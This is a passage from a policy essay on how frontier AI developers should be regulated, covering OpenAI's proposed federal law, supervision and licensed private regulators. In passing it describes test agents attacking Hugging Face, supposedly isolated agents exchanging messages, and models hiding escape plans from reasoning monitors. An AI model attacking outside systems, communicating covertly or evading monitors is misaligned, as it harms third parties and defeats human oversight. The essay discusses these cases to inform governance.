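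Some AI controls resemble the payment example more than the monitoring program. An auditor can check whether a network is connected to the internet, whether the automatic stop ends a run, and whether the staff on duty know who may order a stop. The confusion at OpenAI in September concerned controls like these. The six companies could probably write useful minimum standards for such controls by January. Standards for judging a model's intentions will take longer, and a company that put both sets in one document might make the standards for judging intentions look more reliable than they are.

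### Proposals for binding federal rules

In the accord, the signatories accept that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". OpenAI had already proposed a federal law in June, in its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company wanted Congress to require these internal procedures, among other duties:

- Developers would evaluate severe risks, apply safeguards and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.
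- Large developers would hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, including their internal controls and governance.
- Companies would protect unreleased models from thieves and from their own staff.
- Employees could report severe risks or breaches of the law to managers or regulators without retaliation.

The blueprint is stronger than the accord because companies would face "enforceable consequences" for failing to comply and auditors would work to common standards. Its employee protection also partly fills the gap that the comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley exposes. But it doesn't include an independent board committee or an internal team that checks the controls. Auditors would examine whatever governance a company had chosen, good or bad.

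The blueprint's duty to report incidents covers only those "involving deployed models". A month later, agents in an internal OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the test was not deployment, so the company had nothing to report. But the blueprint also calls for periodic outside assessments of internal use and monitoring, which might have revealed that OpenAI's monitors weren't running on those tests.

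The blueprint would give a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means Congress could weaken the system by underfunding CAISI, since developers could release a model without a completed evaluation whenever CAISI missed a deadline.

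OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which could stop California from adopting its proposed shutdown power. Safety procedures could become stricter or weaker overall, depending on how many of the states' requirements Congress kept.

The blueprint is a company's proposal, and Congress has not passed it or anything like it. The FRONTIER Act, which would use licensed verifiers, is still a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have also worked on a draft, so at least some members of both parties are interested in binding rules.

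The administration has not yet committed to a law. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan. Two days later, Clayton said it was considering mandatory incident reporting. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027, shortly after the six companies are supposed to have their minimum standards, so it could ask to read those standards before deciding what to recommend.

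## Whether AI developers resemble universities, associations or hazardous industries

People who want binding rules usually compare AI developers to hazardous industries. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly, and that drug companies and listed companies also need outside approval. This slightly overstates how independent aviation oversight is, since the FAA delegates some of that work to Boeing's own employees. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit and Anthropic counts safety research among its aims, so a developer can also claim some of the freedom that courts give universities and associations.

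The table compares the four on six points that affect how much freedom an institution should have over its own procedures.

| | Universities | Voluntary associations | Hazardous industries | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from an internal error? | Mostly students, staff and research volunteers | Mostly members | Workers, customers and neighbours | Mostly customers and outsiders |
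| Can they leave? | Often, at a cost | Usually, unless the association controls a trade | Workers and customers can, neighbours hardly | Customers can, outsiders can't |
| Can outsiders judge the decision? | Conduct yes, scholarship seldom | Seldom, if it turns on belief | Often, with training and agreed standards | Containment yes, a model's intentions hardly |
| Does income conflict with purpose? | Sometimes | Seldom | Often | Often, and severely |
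| What is the gain from differing? | Large | Large | Moderate | Large for research methods, small for emergency steps |
| How fast must they decide? | Usually days to months | Usually weeks | Minutes in an emergency | Minutes or hours for a leak, weeks for a release |

### Outsiders, experts and income

When a university wrongly expels a student, it harms one of its own members, but an AI developer's mistakes can also harm outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Errors inside a developer can also spread from one model to the next. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a developer that uses a model with dangerous aims to build new models or monitor the developer's cybersecurity. Ball and Ramakrishnan think developers resemble banks more than drug companies, because a failure in a bank's processes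 can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug manufacturer's later actions seldom make a drug that has already left the factory more dangerous.

Customers can switch to another developer, though a business that has built its software around one model may find this expensive. People who never used the model don't have that option. Employees can resign, but when a worried engineer leaves, the danger remains and the developer loses someone who might have stopped it.

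It is less clear whether outsiders can judge a developer's decisions. Chafee's doubts about judges depend on insiders understanding the matter better, as a church understands its own doctrine. AI developers know more about their models than officials do, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Dangerous traits would probably emerge during training, when it is hardest to tell what a model can do. Because a developer's experts may be guessing too, it has a weaker claim to deference than a physics department. Outsiders don't need to defer at all on containment, since any competent engineer can test whether a stop button works.

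AI developers earn much of their income by releasing capable models, and a safety review may delay those releases. Universities also need money, and may admit weak students for their fees, but the developer's problem is more like the one Boeing had whenever a 737 waited on the production line. An aircraft maker loses orders after a crash, while much of the damage from an AI accident could fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. Lawsuits would make the developer pay for some of that damage, provided that the victims could prove their case and the developer had the money.

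### Variety and speed

Developers learn from one another's procedures. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that the principles behind these frameworks later informed laws in California, New York and Europe. The company is praising its own policy, but it would have had less reason to invent one if a regulator had already fixed the form of such documents.

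*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals, from industry, academia, civil society, a state legislature and Congress. Most treated processes and frameworks as important, but they did not agree on which techniques reduce AI risks best. This uncertainty is a reason to let companies try different ways of testing a model, but a weaker reason to let them differ on whether anyone outside the training team hears about a leak.

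Variety also helps only if developers share their results. University researchers normally publish what they find, but a developer may treat a better safeguard as a trade secret. Even companies willing to share may hesitate because, as Ball notes, direct exchanges between competitors risk breaking antitrust law. He suggests using an intermediary, which could be a government agency or a private body.

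Because AI changes within months, a detailed technical rule can be out of date before it takes effect. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control may do its damage within hours, and hazardous industries deal with emergencies by deciding in advance what staff will do. A pilot with an engine fire, for example, follows memorised steps without debating them. An association has no reason to expel a member that way, because it has time to deliberate.

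On most of these points, an AI developer resembles a chemical plant when it is containing a dangerous training run, but is more like a university department when it is deciding how to study deception in models. A law that treats the whole company as either one will be poorly suited to some of its work.

### What compliance could cost a developer

Suppose forty researchers start a company because they think others are building AI carelessly. When one of them sees an odd test result, she mentions it at lunch, even if she can't yet explain why it bothers her. Her colleagues take her seriously because they joined to find problems like this. They argue at length in release reviews because they would be ashamed to get a decision wrong.

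A new law then prescribes six steps and a form for each. The researcher has to classify her worry, and because a prosecutor may later read what she writes, she waits until she has better evidence. The reviewers start asking whether the file is complete. Managers promote the people whose files go through smoothly, and some of the founders leave. After five years the company keeps excellent records but is worse at noticing danger than it was before the law.

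This complaint extends Fuller's worry about creeping legalism to AI developers. It is more serious than a complaint about wasted time, because the law would have damaged the judgement, candour and commitment that made this company safer than its rivals. An inspector would not see the loss, since all the files would be in order, and repealing the law would not bring back the people who had left.

There is some evidence that a rigid rule can distort a developer's judgement, even when the developer wrote the rule itself. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. According to GovAI, one reason the company rewrote the policy was that this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the same from a law that applies only once a model shows dangerous properties,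 because developers would have a reason not to look for them.

A developer could also appeal to freedom of research and speech, as Hamburger does for scholars who need an ethics board's permission. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so requiring researchers to get approval before publishing code or findings would raise a real constitutional question. But the court also said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Breaking into another company's servers is an act rather than speech, as giving a volunteer hexamethonium was, and a rule about halting a run that does this restricts hardly anything a researcher wants to say.

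A harder problem for the argument from an institution's character is that a law can't easily exempt companies that are sincere about safety, because every developer would claim to have a strong safety culture. A company's commitment may also weaken for reasons other than regulation, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause although no law required it to.

Informal judgement doesn't always work well in a large organisation either. When an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, it had no compulsory form to fill in, but its warning still led to no action. A company of forty people who eat lunch together may not need an escalation rule, but one with thousands of employees probably does. The argument for informal judgement is much stronger against a law that dictates how reviewers must decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because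 that decision depends on people being willing to say what they can't yet prove.

### If everyone makes the same mistake

A safety procedure shared by all developers can fail at all of them at once. For example, regulators might require every developer to scan models' written reasoning for escape plans. If the models learned to keep such plans out of their written reasoning, every developer would miss them, whereas a company using a different method might have noticed.

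Using varied safety methods makes it less likely that every developer misses the same flaw, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw. If they share one method, they all find it or all miss it, so the chance of a miss stays at 10%. If their methods are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one misses it rises to about 41%. So if a single company's mistake is enough to cause a disaster, variety alone makes the disaster more likely. Variety becomes valuable when the developer that finds the flaw warns the others and they act on the warning.

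Insurers have particular reason to fear simultaneous failures, because they rely on premiums from unaffected customers to cover losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. It also recommends a national database of AI incidents, which might help developers learn from one another's mistakes.

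This objection applies much more to shared tools and tests than to shared duties. Two companies may both have to be able to halt a run, but they can build their switches differently. Developers also copy one another voluntarily, so leaving them alone wouldn't guarantee five independent methods.

### Floors and ceilings

When the law sets a minimum, companies may do no more than that. Once a company has met the standard, its finance chief may ask why it should pay for a safeguard that the law doesn't require. OpenAI's more modest framework for regulators suggests that companies do think this way about what they promise, whatever they then do.

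How easily a minimum standard becomes the most a company does depends on what the company gets for meeting it. Under Dean Ball's proposal for private regulation, a certified developer would be safe from most lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, so exceeding the standard would earn it no extra protection from those lawsuits. Under California's more careful new law on independent verifiers, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from a model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company that passed the audit but ignored an obvious danger could still lose in court, so it has a reason to keep looking for dangers.

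Regulators can also raise the minimum standard. The European code does this to some extent by requiring rewritten frameworks to be "state of the art". The objection holds only if companies would otherwise do more than the minimum, and even the best developer may do so this year but stop after a bad quarter.

### Who can afford the paperwork

Some compliance costs are nearly the same for a company of any size, as the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley showed. If an audit team and its records cost $20 million a year, that is 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 0.1% of a $20 billion one. Uniform procedures could therefore protect the largest developers from new competitors, which may be one reason some of them support regulation.

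Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI. This would spare start-ups the burden and let officials concentrate on a few companies. However, a cheaper model from an uncovered developer might also be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely.

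Rules that differ between places also raise costs. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two auditing laws partly because they might add to regulatory fragmentation. A company that must satisfy several states and the European Union might save money under one uniform procedure, even a fairly demanding one.

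### Stopping alone

The main economic argument for common rules is that a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, as Anthropic said when it dropped its pledge. Suppose two developers find that their monitoring can't detect a certain kind of deception, and each would need two months to fix it. Both would rather pause, but each may continue for fear that the other will. A law that requires both to pause removes that fear, at least between companies it covers. A developer in a country without such a law could still continue, and the others would cite it as a reason not to pause.

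The strength of this argument depends on how much a stop would harm the company. A two-month pause could change who leads the industry, but halting one leaking run for an afternoon does a large company very little harm, so competition is a poor excuse for not doing it. The argument is strongest for long pauses, where regulators would also need the most confidence that stopping was right.

A uniform rule doesn't remove the temptation to conceal failures. If the law required a pause whenever monitoring failed a test, each company would still gain by reporting that its monitoring had passed. Someone outside the companies would have to run the test or check the results, because otherwise the rule would mostly burden companies that report honestly.

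### Rules for the company and not the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment, mainly concerns what should bring a developer under the law. California's vetoed bill used the computing power and cost of training a model to decide this. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Lawmakers would also have to define when a modified model counts as new, which gets harder as companies continually combine and adjust models.

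A company's annual spending changes more slowly. A law that used spending to decide which developers it covered could require them to report regularly on any dangerous capability they had found in any model they were training, storing or using. It could also cover failures not tied to a particular model, such as an employee's sabotage, the theft of a valuable algorithm or the quiet abolition of a safety committee. California's SB 53 partly follows this approach. It uses computing power to determine which developers it covers, but many of its duties concern the company's conduct.

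This approach standardises who must comply and which activities the law can reach, but it doesn't settle how much freedom the developer keeps, and it could include required steps. Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible requirements, from disclosure through a chief risk officer to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, without choosing among them. A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, though courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one.

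### Supervisors with discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a GovAI post that gives his own views, Wills proposes something closer to bank supervision. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees at any level and observe meetings. At first they might only pass good practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

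The law would standardise the officials' access and powers, and developers would keep their own procedures until a supervisor objected to one. Supervisors could also adapt their orders to each company's character, which a uniform timetable can't do. They might tell OpenAI to give engineers a direct route to its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic relies on a single officer, so they might ask it who takes over when he is away.

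The same discretion allows officials to be arbitrary, and a company may not know in advance what will satisfy them. Wills also warns that supervisors may defer too much to an industry that pays far better than the government, and that hackers may target them for the secrets they hold. Regulators can reduce the risk of deference by rotating staff among the companies they supervise and making them wait before taking jobs there. They also need enough staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank groups. Teams of that size for five AI developers would require 75 to 100 specialists.

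### Licensed private regulators

Ball doubts that a single government regulator would work well. Congress might underfund it, and lawyers, doctors and other professionals whose work AI threatens might lobby it to hold the technology back. He proposes that a government commission instead license several private bodies, which would set safety and security standards and audit their members every year. Developers could choose whether to join one. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

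Ball drew heavily on Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets, which she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out in a 2023 paper. The main difference is that their version would require developers to join a private regulator. Both proposals standardise the conditions for a licence and leave the detailed rules to competing private regulators. Developers with the same regulator might end up with similar procedures, while a company that publishes its models for anyone to run could join a regulator with rules written for that.

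Ball's proposal includes a safeguard against the drift towards lenient verifiers, a concern raised in AI Frontiers. If a private body behaves negligently, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their legal protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax bodies. But officials may hesitate to use a penalty that also harms companies that did nothing wrong. Because there are only a handful of large developers, each body would also depend on one or two clients, which would make it hard to be strict with them.

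The liability protection offered for certification is poorly suited to internal accidents. Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes a test and defrauds strangers. A certificate would therefore not have protected OpenAI from liability for the Hugging Face attack, and the prospect of certification gives a developer little extra reason to let a private body examine its tests. The body could still require secure testing for certification.

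Supporters also disagree about what verifiers should examine. Fathom, a nonprofit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, wants government to set standards for results. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom author describes verification as an "independent crash test" of the products rather than an audit of whether a developer kept its word. That would leave almost every internal procedure to the company. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers also audit how developers manage risk. Verifiers would need that kind of audit to find out whether the engineer on duty at night knows who can stop a run.
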